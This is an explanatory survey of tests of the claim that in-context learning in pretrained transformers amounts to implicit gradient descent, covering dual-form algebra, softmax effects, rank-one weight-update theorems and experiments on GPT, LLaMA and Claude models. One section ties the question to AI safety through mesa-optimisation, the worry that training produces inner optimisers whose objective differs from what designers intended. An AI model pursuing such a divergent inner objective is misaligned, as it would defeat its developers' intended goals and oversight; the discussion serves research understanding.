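# Tests of the implicit gradient descent account of in-context learning in pretrained language models

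## In-context learning, fine-tuning and the claim that they are the same process

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers adjusted during training). Fine-tuning, an older method, changes the weights by gradient descent until the model does the task well. Since 2022, a number of researchers have argued that the two are the same process, and that a model with examples in its prompt is in effect running gradient descent on them. Most of the early evidence came from small networks trained on regression problems. To test whether the claim also holds for language models trained on ordinary text, researchers have mainly prompted a model, fine-tuned a copy of it on the same examples, and compared the results.

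### Prompting and fine-tuning

A short prompt for classifying film reviews might look like this:

```
Sentence: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: positive
Sentence: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: negative
Sentence: The script wastes a fine cast. Sentiment:
```

The two finished lines are demonstrations, each with an input and an answer. The last sentence is the query, the new input that the model must answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the experimenter takes the more probable of "positive" and "negative" as the model's answer. Without the demonstrations, the setting is called zero-shot.

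The term "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. The gain from demonstrations often grew with model size. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training, and much of the later dispute is about this question.

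Fine-tuning starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves every weight a little the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Suppose a model with a single weight w predicts y = wx and is trained on two examples, (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = 4). The loss is half the squared error, and w starts at 0. The gradients on the two examples are −2 and −8, which average −5, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 0.5. The next step moves it to 0.875, and further steps bring it closer to 2. This is full-batch gradient descent, which takes each step on the average loss of all the examples. Sequential gradient descent takes one step per example in turn, so the order of the examples can matter. The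 same rule applies to a language model with billions of weights. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working from the loss at the output back through the layers.

In-context learning happens entirely in the forward pass, the single run through the layers that turns a prompt into a prediction, and involves no such backward computation. Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). A transformer represents each token by a vector, its hidden state. Each layer updates that vector first through attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and then through a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

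Attention works through three further vectors per token, which the layer computes by multiplying the hidden state by three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. (The attention query has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt; the overlap of terms is unfortunate but standard.) To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of its attention query with the key of every token it may draw on, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length d. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the sum of the values under those weights:

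Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

In GPT-type models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The demonstrations can therefore affect the answer to the query only through their keys and values. In the gradient descent account, these keys and values supply the hidden weight update.

### Where the account came from

The account began with toy models. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out a gradient step for a linear model, or an update for ridge regression, which solves the same kind of problem by a direct formula. They then trained transformers on sequences of regression problems. On problems without noise, the predictions of their main 16-layer model were closest to those of ordinary least squares, the exact best fit, and clearly further from those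 of a single gradient descent step. In parallel, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a simpler construction, one attention layer without the softmax, can perform one gradient step on the squared error. When they trained such a layer on regression problems, it matched their construction almost exactly. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent, and the team had to add a correction for the curvature of the loss to describe them.

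Von Oswald and colleagues conjectured that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) went much further in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, arguing that in-context learning is "implicit finetuning". They based this on a rewriting of the attention formula and on comparisons with actual fine-tuning in two pretrained GPT models, of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters.

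The shared vocabulary makes it easy to miss a difference between the two settings. A regression prompt contains everything needed for the answer, because enough pairs of x and y determine the line. Two film reviews are far too few to teach a model what English words imply about a critic's mood, so the model must have learned that beforehand. The demonstrations may mostly establish which of many possible tasks the text calls for, since a bare review could just as well be followed by another review or the name of a newspaper. It isn't obvious that fitting a function to examples is the right description of this process.

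### Three claims that share a name

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that the toy studies and Dai and colleagues use "gradient descent" to mean incompatible things. With later work included, there are three claims to distinguish.

According to the strong version, the implicit descent acts on the language model's own weights. If this is right, the prompt above affects the model roughly as fine-tuning on two film reviews would. Deutch and colleagues call this the "strong ICL-GD correspondence" and attribute it to Dai and colleagues. It is the easiest of the three versions to test, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model and check the result.

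In the sub-model version, gradient descent acts on a much smaller model, such as a linear regression, that the network represents internally. The toy studies examine this version. For the one-weight model above, the gradient on an example is (wx − y)x, which a layer or two could plausibly compute, whereas the gradient for a whole language model depends on every layer, including those after the layer doing the computing. But the sub-model version is harder to test by fine-tuning, because one has to know which part of the network to fine-tune. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) found it computationally infeasible to search through all the candidates, so they used two educated guesses instead.

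The weakest claim is that one can write the effect of a context as a change of weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved a version of it for a simplified transformer block in *Learning without training*. If one removes the context and changes one matrix in the feed-forward network by the right amount, the block's output for a given token stays exactly the same. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any token and any block, and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends it to blocks built like those of Google's Gemma models.

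These results are theorems, but they don't establish either of the other claims. The network never computes the changed matrix, and the change differs from one query token to the next, whereas fine-tuning produces one new set of weights for all queries. The equivalence also holds for prompts that contain no task and for untrained networks. Dherin and colleagues show that the token-by-token changes take the form of gradient steps, but they add that this follows from algebra, because for any sequence of additions to a matrix, one can choose losses that make it gradient descent. They base the case for real learning on other evidence, chiefly an experiment in which the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as the gradients of actual fine-tuning. That experiment used a transformer on regression problems, so it did not test the claim in pretrained language models.

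### All pretrained models, or some possible model

Claims that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent also differ in how many models they cover. Shen and colleagues separate two hypotheses. The universal hypothesis is that the equivalence holds for any well-defined task and any transformer weights produced by self-supervised pretraining (training to predict unlabelled text), with gradient descent acting on the whole model or on a sub-model. The existence hypothesis is that, for a given task, the equivalence holds for some transformer weights.

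The toy results support the existence hypothesis, because they concern what the architecture can express and what it learns when trained only on the task in question. Shen and colleagues argue that these results are not even partial evidence for the universal hypothesis. That seems a little too strong, since a mechanism that a single layer can implement and that training readily produces is at least a better candidate than one nobody has observed. But they are right that inferring the universal hypothesis from these results requires a further step.

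The universal hypothesis has the opposite weakness, because one pretrained model that fails on one task is enough to refute it. Shen and colleagues concede that it may be too strong, and that a more reasonable hypothesis might restrict the tasks or the number of demonstrations. They could not specify the restrictions, so they tested the general statement. A negative result therefore does not rule out that some language models do something like gradient descent on some tasks.

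### What counts as the same

The least demanding standard for comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned copy is that they give the same answers. In the one-weight example, gradient descent ends at w = 2 and answers 6 to a query of x = 3, but dividing 4 by 2 gives the same w and the same answer without computing a gradient. The same problem arises with real classifiers. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports experiments in which in-context learning behaved similarly both to gradient descent and to nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by its most similar examples, when both were trained on the same demonstrations. The two methods have little in common as algorithms, so similar behaviour is weak evidence that in-context learning works like either of them.

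Shen and colleagues use a stricter standard. They compare probabilities across the whole vocabulary as well as the top answer, arguing that two algorithms can reach the same result by different steps, as sorting algorithms do. Their formal definition requires the prompted model and the updated model to agree for every choice of demonstrations and every query in the task. They call this "algorithmic equivalence", although strictly it constrains only the outputs and not the steps that produce them.

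A stricter standard requires prompting and fine-tuning to make the same internal changes. The researcher records the model's hidden states on a query zero-shot, with demonstrations, and after fine-tuning but without demonstrations. Subtracting the zero-shot state from each of the other two gives two change vectors, whose cosine similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. Dai and colleagues introduced these comparisons. They are harder to pass by accident, but a score above that of random noise is weak evidence, because any two procedures that raise the probability of the right answer may push the hidden states partly the same way. A low score is also ambiguous because, as Deutch and colleagues note, the measures presuppose that every layer takes part in the descent in one specific way. Such a score can count against the strong version of the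 account without ruling out a small regression somewhere in the middle layers.

The account makes the strongest claim, that the two processes use the same algorithm. To show this, one would want to find the intermediate quantities of gradient descent inside the network, such as the current estimate of w and the error on each example, and then show that the network uses them. Akyürek and colleagues made a start in their toy models by decoding weight vectors from the hidden states of late layers, though a quantity can be present in a hidden state without affecting the answer. Most tests on language models compare only answers or internal changes. Negative results from these tests are more conclusive than positive ones, because two systems that give different answers can't be running the same algorithm on the same data, but different algorithms can produce the same answers.

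### The link to learned optimisers

The question matters partly because of AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, coined "mesa-optimisation" for the case where training produces a network that itself runs an optimisation algorithm. They worried that such a network's objective might differ from the one its designers trained it on. Von Oswald and colleagues state that their trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". If GPT models did the same when given a few examples, learned optimisers would already be in everyday use. Their inner objective of fitting the demonstrations seems harmless, but their existence would show that ordinary pretraining can produce optimisers that nobody designed.

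For Hubinger and colleagues, though, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without optimising for anything. The two papers that launched the debate differ greatly by that standard. Von Oswald and colleagues' result could have failed, because only particular weights make an attention layer perform a gradient step on the regression loss, and training might have produced others. For a single layer without softmax, training did produce those weights. Even so, one gradient step on a linear model is a simple operation, already close in form to attention without softmax, and it is debatable whether it counts as search.

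The rewriting that Dai and colleagues use, by contrast, applies to every attention layer without a softmax, whatever its weights, so it cannot be used to distinguish layers that optimise from layers that do not. Several of the properties that they list as common to in-context learning and fine-tuning also result from their set-up, because they fine-tuned on the same examples, in the same order, and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. Their argument therefore depends on their measurements of the GPT models.

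## How attention can be rewritten as a weight update

The algebra behind Dai and colleagues' argument is short, and most of it is older than the transformer. It starts from a linear layer, which multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W to give the output y = Wx. For such a layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is the gradient with respect to y, a column vector, times xᵀ, a row vector. A column times a row gives a matrix, called an outer product. Each gradient step on a training input xᵢ therefore adds an outer product eᵢxᵢᵀ to the weights, where the error signal eᵢ is minus the learning rate times the gradient with respect to the output. If training starts from W₀, the weights afterwards are

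W = W₀ + Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ

and the output for a new input x is

Wx = W₀x + Σ eᵢ(xᵢ · x)

The last sum is attention without the softmax, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values, and the new input as the query. For example, when the one-weight model is trained on (1, 2) and (2, 4), the two error signals on its first full-batch step are 0.1 and 0.2. For a new input of 3, the sum is 0.1 × (1 × 3) + 0.2 × (2 × 3) = 1.5. The updated weight of 0.5 gives the same answer, since 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

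Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, restated the result in these modern terms. They say none of the mathematics is new. Aizerman and colleagues showed in 1964 that the perceptron, an early one-layer classifier, has such a "dual form", and textbooks have repeated the result since. Irie and colleagues used the dual form to study small trained networks, because its dot products show which training examples contribute most to the answer on a test input.

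### From attention back to gradient descent

Dai and colleagues run the argument in the other direction. Take one attention head in a prompted model. Let X′ hold the hidden states of the demonstration tokens, and X those of the query's own earlier tokens. The head has a matrix Wᵥ that produces values and a matrix Wₖ that produces keys. Dai and colleagues drop the softmax and the division by √d, "for ease of qualitative analysis", which leaves this output for an attention query q:

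WᵥX(WₖX)ᵀq + WᵥX′(WₖX′)ᵀq

The first term contains no demonstrations. Call its matrix M₀. The second term is a sum over demonstration tokens, each with a value vᵢ and a key kᵢ, so the whole output is

(M₀ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

This has the same form as the trained linear layer, with M₀ in place of the initial weights and the values in place of the error signals. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients". On their reading, the model computes them during the forward pass and applies them through attention.

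For example, suppose the demonstrations supply two keys, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with values 2 and −1, and the attention query is (0.6, 0.8). Linear attention gives 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. The outer products of the values and keys add up to the one-row matrix (2, −1), and multiplying that matrix by the query also gives 0.4.

But the form of an update is weak evidence of the process that produced it. Irie and colleagues showed that every linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to an attention system, but not that every attention system came from gradient descent. A sum of outer products doesn't suggest gradient descent either, because any matrix can be written as one, usually in many ways. For example, the matrix (2, −1) could just as well come from a single key (2, −1) with the value 1.

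M₀ is also an odd candidate for "initial weights". The model computes it from the query's tokens instead of storing it, so it changes whenever the query does. Above the first layer, the demonstrations have already altered those tokens' hidden states, so M₀ also differs from the matrix that the head would use zero-shot.

### What the softmax changes

Real GPT models do have a softmax. In the example, the scores 0.6 and 0.8 turn into weights of about 0.45 and 0.55, and the output is about 0.35 instead of 0.4. (The division by √d only rescales the scores, so it is left out here.) The small difference hides a larger one, which appears when the query changes length:

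| Attention query | Fixed matrix (2, −1) | Softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| (6, 8) | 4.0 | −0.64 |

Doubling the query doubles the output of any fixed matrix. With softmax attention, doubling the query widens the gap between the two scores, which moves attention weight towards the value −1 and lowers the output to about 0.20. No single weight update therefore reproduces what this head does with the two demonstrations.

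The softmax also changes how the demonstrations combine with the rest of the prompt. A gradient step leaves W₀x in place and adds something to it. With a softmax, the weights must sum to one, so attention to the demonstrations comes at the expense of the query's own tokens. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives the exact formula:

output = (1 − α) × output from the query's own tokens + α × output from the demonstrations

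Here α is the share of attention that falls on the demonstrations, and it varies with the attention query. The same work shows that the demonstrations' part can still be written in terms of a weight matrix, but each example's coefficient has to be recomputed for every new query.

The practical importance of this is less clear than the algebra suggests. The first three softmax outputs in the table lie almost on a straight line, so a fixed matrix plus a constant would fit them well. That fit would fail on the last row, where extending the line gives about −1.0. The softmax is nearly linear when the scores are small and becomes less so as they grow, so the size of the error in a language model is an empirical question.

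### The missing error

A second gap would remain even if language models had no softmax. In real gradient descent on a squared error, the error signal contains the prediction minus the target, so learning stops when the predictions match the targets. In the one-weight model, the error signals on the two examples are 0.1 and 0.2 at the first step and 0.075 and 0.15 at the second, and they shrink towards zero as the weight approaches 2.

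In the dual form, the product of Wᵥ and a token's hidden state takes the place of the error signal in gradient descent. Dai and colleagues do not specify a loss, target or prediction. Suppose the demonstration with key (1, 0) and value 2 appears twice. A learner that takes a full gradient step on the squared error fits the first copy exactly, so the second produces no update. Linear attention adds the value again, so the matrix becomes (4, −1) and the output for that key is 4.

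One can supply a loss afterwards. *When Thoughts Become Memory* notes that Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ is exactly one gradient step, with a learning rate of 1, on the loss

½ Σ ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖²

provided that W starts at zero. From zero, every prediction is zero, so the error equals the target and the missing term does no harm. Dai and colleagues' update starts from M₀, however, and a gradient step on this loss from M₀ would have to use vᵢ − M₀kᵢ. The loss also describes a peculiar task, which is to predict each token's value from the same token's key. That amounts to storing the tokens in a memory. It isn't the task of predicting "positive" from a film review, unless the model's weights happen to make the two coincide.

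In *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) construct a linear attention layer whose weights make it perform a true gradient step, as von Oswald and colleagues' hand-built weights do. The layer is designed for models that answer with the help of retrieved documents. Each token holds the input features and the target side by side, and the value projection computes the prediction minus the target. When Li and colleagues trained such layers on linear problems, the trained layers closely matched the construction. The match weakened on real datasets with skewed features, such as California house prices, after they added nonlinear layers. They present the construction as a guide for designing an adaptation method and say that it is not a literal model of what language models compute.

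The dual form therefore leaves open whether pretrained models learn in context by implicit gradient descent. It puts the attention values where gradient descent would use an error signal, but a pretrained model's values may or may not contain one.

### An exact result for the next layer

Dherin and colleagues get around the softmax by leaving attention as it is and placing the weight change in the feed-forward network that follows. Let a be the attention output for a query token without the context, and a_C the output for the same token with it. The first matrix of the feed-forward network, W, multiplies whichever of the two it receives. To remove the context and keep the result, one needs a change ΔW with

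(W + ΔW)a = Wa_C

and this one works for any a other than zero:

ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying the weight change by a gives W(a_C − a), which is exactly the missing part, because aᵀa = ‖a‖². The change is a single outer product, so it has rank one. Many other matrices would give the same result, but Dherin and colleagues prove that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

The formula's weight update depends on the query token through the vector a. Suppose W = (1, 1), and for a first query the context moves the attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The layer gives 1 without the context and 3 with it. The formula gives ΔW = (2, 0), and the new matrix (3, 1) does turn (1, 0) into 3. Now suppose that for a second query the context moves the output from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The layer should give 2, but the matrix (3, 1) gives 1. Only the matrix (3, 2) gives the correct result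 for both queries, and it will usually give the wrong result for a third.

The formula also contains a_C, the attention output computed with the demonstrations in context. By the time the model has computed a_C, it has already extracted whatever it will from the demonstrations, and the weight change expresses that result in another form.

Real transformer blocks need a second correction because they also add the attention output directly to the feed-forward network's output. Dherin and colleagues handle this by adding the vector a_C − a to the block's last bias. Part of the context's effect is therefore an added vector rather than a change to a weight matrix, and they note that this vector resembles task vectors.

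The experiments confirm that the algebra holds in practice despite rounding errors. In a 10-layer transformer that Dherin and colleagues trained on linear regression, the patched blocks without context matched the original blocks with context to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, the December 2025 extension of the theorem, found a similarly close match in a 5-layer regression model. It also found that the pattern of similarity between updates at different token positions looked much the same in every block, but the updates for the last token showed no consistent relation from block to block. One might expect some relation if each layer were taking another gradient step on the same loss, though layers work with different representations, so their updates need not agree.

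*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* reports the test on language models. One of its prompts asked Gemma 3 for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. The researchers then removed the prompt and computed a new set of patched weights for every token of the answer. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model chose the same tokens as the original. With 16-bit numbers, agreement dropped to 87.5%, and a numerically more stable version of the patch restored it to 100%. However, the prompt contained no demonstrations, so gradient descent had no examples to fit.

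### Making the change permanent

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, asked when a prompt can be converted into a permanent weight change that works for every query, as fine-tuning does. For attention without a softmax, they first tried to absorb the prompt into the existing key and value matrices, and showed that this is impossible in general. With the new matrices, the query's tokens alone would have to produce the same sum of key–value products as the demonstrations and query together. This fails when the query's hidden states are all zero, because its tokens then contribute zero under any key and value matrices, while the demonstrations still contribute Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ.

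The problem also arises when the query is one ordinary token, not just with an artificial all-zero input. New key and value matrices then yield a single outer product, but reproducing the prompt's effect generally requires a sum of several.

In their comparison, Dai and colleagues fine-tune only the key and value matrices, so even in their simplified version of attention, fine-tuning generally can't reproduce the effect of the demonstrations exactly for every query. It might still come close on the queries that matter.

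Chen and colleagues solve the problem by adding a new parameter to each attention layer, a matrix that the layer adds to its sum of key–value products. Setting this matrix to Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ stores the prompt permanently. In the small example, the matrix would be (2, −1), and the two demonstrations could be deleted. The method extends to other kinds of linearised attention, which replace the softmax with a function that separates queries from keys.

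Chen and colleagues tested the conversion on a 12-layer linear transformer, using a task in which certain letters must always be followed by whatever followed them earlier in the sequence. Accuracy was 99.95% with the prompt, 2.23% without it, and 99.95% again after the conversion. The conversion copies the contents of attention's memory into a parameter without computing an error or minimising a loss. A weight change can therefore reproduce the prompt's effect exactly and permanently without gradient descent.

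The method is only approximate for models with a softmax. In GPT-2, removing the prompt changed the output scores by 16.56% in relative terms. The difference fell to 9.17% after the conversion, so a fixed change recovered a little under half of the prompt's effect. A better approximation of the softmax might recover more. The converted model still retained some of the prompt's content. After conversion with a sentence saying that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, it continued "He is the CEO of" with "Microsoft", while the unconverted model wrote about a cryptocurrency exchange.

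### What an identity can say about learning

Dherin and colleagues' proof uses very little about contexts. If any vector g replaces a_C, the same formula gives a rank-one change that makes the layer treat a as if it were g. *A Simple Generalisation* states the result this way, for an arbitrary pair of vectors. The patched block, given only the query, can therefore reproduce the original block's output at any position in the prompt, even at a token in the first demonstration. Because the theorem is so general, it can't explain why a model answers better after some contexts than after others, which a theory of in-context learning has to explain.

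The theorem provides a quantity to measure, the implicit weight update, but doesn't determine how it changes as examples are added. Dherin and colleagues replaced the attention layer with a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time. The theorem covers both designs, so both have implicit weight updates. In the attention-based model, each further example changed the implicit weights less and less, as one would expect of a learner that is settling on an answer. In the recurrent model, the changes didn't settle. This difference, which only the experiment could show, is evidence about how the two models process examples.

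Dherin and colleagues tested how well a single update can replace the query-specific ones. For a one-layer model trained on regression, they used least squares to average the updates for up to 100 queries into what they call a "thought patch". As they used more queries, the patched model's predictions on new queries approached those of the model with the full context.

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) tested a fixed rank-one update based on Dherin and colleagues' formula as a baseline. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open pretrained language model, with 16 examples for each of six tasks, such as finding antonyms or doubling a number. The fixed update averaged 12.8%, compared with 89.3% when the same examples were in the prompt. It scored 59% on naming capital cities and zero on French translation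 and both arithmetic tasks.

Skianis and Likas trained a rank-one change by ordinary gradient descent and it reached 88.2%, so the rank-one form wasn't the obstacle. They caution that they tuned the baseline only lightly and that a better implementation might do much more. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a match for one query token at a time, but it makes it harder to treat the implicit update as the outcome of a short fine-tuning run.

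The gradient descent account also makes a prediction that does not follow from these identities. If demonstrations act through error signals, a demonstration should contribute little when the model already expects its answer and a lot when the answer is surprising. Attention does not guarantee this, so it holds in a language model only if pretraining has produced value projections that compare the expected answer with the one in the prompt.

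## Whether pretrained models meet the assumptions of the toy proofs

The toy layers of von Oswald and colleagues, both hand-built and trained, compare the current prediction with the answer in the prompt. Shen and colleagues argue that this gives no reason to expect language models to do the same. Their much stronger argument is that language models are trained on a different objective. They also say that language models' weights look nothing like the hand-built ones.

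### Two training objectives

Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token. Training searches for weights that minimise

average over texts of Σ −log p(token | all earlier tokens)

The toy studies use what Shen and colleagues call the ICL objective, which minimises

average over tasks f and inputs x of loss(f(xᵢ), output for the prompt x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xᵢ)

In most of von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, f is a random linear function of ten variables, the prompt contains ten demonstrations, and the loss is computed only on the answer to the query. Every training step uses new functions.

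A toy model is trained and tested on the same family of tasks, always in the same format of inputs followed by answers. It can do well only by learning from the demonstrations. A language model trains on some text with this structure, such as glossaries and tables, but most of its loss comes from other text.

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that when a single linear attention layer is trained on linear regression problems, the weights with the lowest possible loss perform one step of gradient descent. This result depends on the training objective, and the theorem does not apply to models with dozens of softmax attention layers trained to predict ordinary text.

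The training data can determine which algorithm a transformer learns, even when the tasks stay the same. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, trained transformers from scratch on conjunctions, which are rules such as "the second and seventh bits are 1 and the sixth is 0". Some were trained on prompts that always began with a teaching sequence, the shortest list of examples that fits only one rule. These models gave perfect answers straight after the sequence but did poorly on prompts without one. Models trained on random examples could not use a teaching sequence this way and needed more examples. Feed-forward networks trained by gradient descent also needed more examples than a teaching sequence provides, so the transformers that could use one were not imitating such a network.

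The word "transformer" causes some of the confusion because it covers both pretrained language models and small models trained on toy tasks. The Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* criticises von Oswald and colleagues for this ambiguity in their abstract, where they promise an understanding of "optimized Transformers that learn in-context". GPT fits that description, but their experiments use small models and toy tasks. The difference in training objectives doesn't show that language models learn in some other way, since training on text prediction might favour gradient descent for different reasons.

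### The hand-built weights

In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each token holds an input x and its answer y, one above the other. The matrices are

```
W_K = W_Q = | I   0 |      W_V = | 0    0 |      P = (η/N) × identity
            | 0   0 |            | W₀  −I |
```

Here, I is an identity matrix, W₀ holds the starting weights of the linear model, η is the learning rate and N is the number of demonstrations. The key and query matrices keep x and delete y. The value matrix computes W₀x − y, the prediction minus the answer. The projection P scales the result before the layer adds it to the token.

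In the first step of the earlier one-weight model, with a query of 3, P is 0.05, the values are −2 and −4, and the keys are 1 and 2. The layer computes 0.05 × (−2 × 1 × 3 − 4 × 2 × 3) = −1.5 and writes it into the empty answer slot of the query token. A final change of sign gives 1.5, the same answer as one real gradient step.

Shen and colleagues object that these matrices are mostly zeros. They assume x and y have 4,096 entries each, the length of a hidden state in LLaMA-7B, so more than 99.99% of the entries in W_K and W_Q must be zero, and about 75% of those in W_V. When they counted the weights below a small threshold in LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, they found far fewer than the construction requires.

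This test is unreliable because the number of zeros depends on the coordinates. When x and y are one number each, W_K has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so three of its four entries are zero. If the network instead stores x and y along two diagonal directions, at 45 degrees to the original axes, the matching W_K has the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). It now has no zeros, but every attention score stays the same. In the toy models, the experimenters set the coordinates by feeding in x and y in separate slots. There is no obvious reason for a language model to keep inputs and answers in separate coordinates, so it could carry out the construction with dense matrices.

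A better test would measure properties that rotation doesn't change, such as rank, the number of independent directions that a matrix does not reduce to zero. Von Oswald and colleagues note that only the products W_KᵀW_Q and PW_V have to match the construction. Their ranks should equal the lengths of x and y, respectively. But low rank alone would prove little, because each attention head in LLaMA-7B has keys of length 128, so its W_KᵀW_Q has a rank of at most 128 out of 4,096, whatever the head computes.

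The construction has two more specific properties that would be harder to match by accident. W_KᵀW_Q scales every direction it keeps by the same factor, and the head writes only into directions that don't affect its keys and queries. Checking for these properties would test only plain gradient descent, because the curvature correction in von Oswald and colleagues' deeper models also changes the inputs.

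Von Oswald and colleagues compared the products in their toy models. They found a close match for a single layer and, after correcting for scale, for one layer applied three times in a row. In deeper models whose layers had separate weights, their simple correction worked only for some training runs. Shen and colleagues counted small weights in LLaMA and GPT-J but did not compare the products, so their count does not show whether those models contain a rotated version of the construction.

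They also object that P, which equals η/N times the identity, depends on the number of demonstrations, N, whereas a model's weights are fixed. They add that P would be infinite with no demonstrations. But N appears only because von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the demonstrations. Mahankali and colleagues sum the losses instead, which removes N.

But with that repair, the step grows with the length of the prompt. If P stays at 0.05 in the example, two demonstrations move the weight from 0 to 0.5, and four copies of each move it to 2, the correct value. Eight copies of each move it to 4, and the model answers 12 instead of 6. A softmax could limit the problem, since each demonstration's share of the attention falls as the prompt gets longer. The objection therefore applies to the exact linear construction, but less to a rough version of it in a real transformer.

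Finally, Shen and colleagues tested GPT-J checkpoints from 310,000 to 380,000 training steps on four text classification datasets, with eight demonstrations each. Accuracy stayed nearly constant while the key, query and value weights kept changing. They conclude that many different weight settings can produce in-context learning, so a proof for a single setting is not enough.

This is correct as a point about proofs, but it's weak evidence about the mechanism. Many different sets of weights implement the construction, because one can rotate or rescale its matrices without changing the output. An average over all weights also can't show whether the few heads that matter for in-context learning have changed. The argument would also count against almost any other mechanism, such as the one GPT-J uses to recall the capital of France, which presumably kept working during those 70,000 steps. Checkpoints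 from when in-context learning first appears would be more useful, since one could see whether any heads approach the construction at the same time.

### Toy tasks as text

Another approach is to write the toy tasks as text, give them to ordinary language models, and see which known algorithm their answers resemble. Bhattamishra and colleagues did this with Boolean functions, which map a string of bits to 0 or 1. They gave LLaMA-2-70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a short instruction and a list of labelled bit strings, with a new random function in each of 100 trials. On conjunctions and majority rules, all three models did at least as well as a nearest-neighbour classifier for strings of up to seven bits. GPT-4 was still slightly ahead at 15 bits.

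They also found attention heads in GPT-2 that can do nearest-neighbour lookup. They froze GPT-2's weights and trained new input and output layers around them on a task where the correct label for each string of bits was the label of the most similar earlier string. Accuracy was almost perfect, and some heads attended to the nearest neighbour's label. A frozen transformer with random weights did little better than chance, so GPT-2 must have learned these heads from text. But the new layers could encode the bits in a form that suited the heads, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 uses them this way on ordinary prompts.

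Bhattamishra and colleagues discuss how the language models compare with nearest neighbours, not with gradient descent. When they tested transformers trained from scratch, they also tested a feed-forward network trained by gradient descent. In one task, each input had ten bits, and the label was 1 when exactly one of two unidentified bits was 1. With 140 examples, the feed-forward network reached 100% accuracy, while the transformer stayed at 53.7%, close to guessing. A task like this could also help to distinguish language models from gradient descent on a small network.

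Regression prompts give a more detailed picture. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave 12 language models 50 numerical examples at a time and compared their errors with those of standard statistical methods. In one test, the output was a multiple of one of three inputs, and the other two were irrelevant. The average errors over 100 runs included:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
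|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Claude 3 Opus also did well on curved functions, including some that Vacareanu and colleagues invented so that no model could have seen them in training. On a rising line with waves in it, eight of the ten best methods were language models. Functions generated by random neural networks were harder for the language models. To check whether the models were only looking up similar examples, Vacareanu and colleagues compared them with 70 variants of nearest neighbours. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet beat all 70 on every dataset.

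The statistical methods included several small neural networks, which learn by gradient steps, but not the algorithm from the toy proofs, a linear model trained for a set number of gradient steps. Gradient boosting, despite its name, builds a series of decision trees. The inputs have a variance of 1 and the relevant weight averages 50, so one full-batch step from zero, with a learning rate of 1, would leave an average error of roughly 10. Claude 3 Opus was far more accurate than that. Its result rules out a single plain gradient step on the raw inputs, but is compatible with many steps, a direct formula, or detecting that the output is always the same multiple of one input. GPT-4 kept improving as the number of examples rose from 20 to 500, so there is also no sign of the overshoot that a fixed P would cause.

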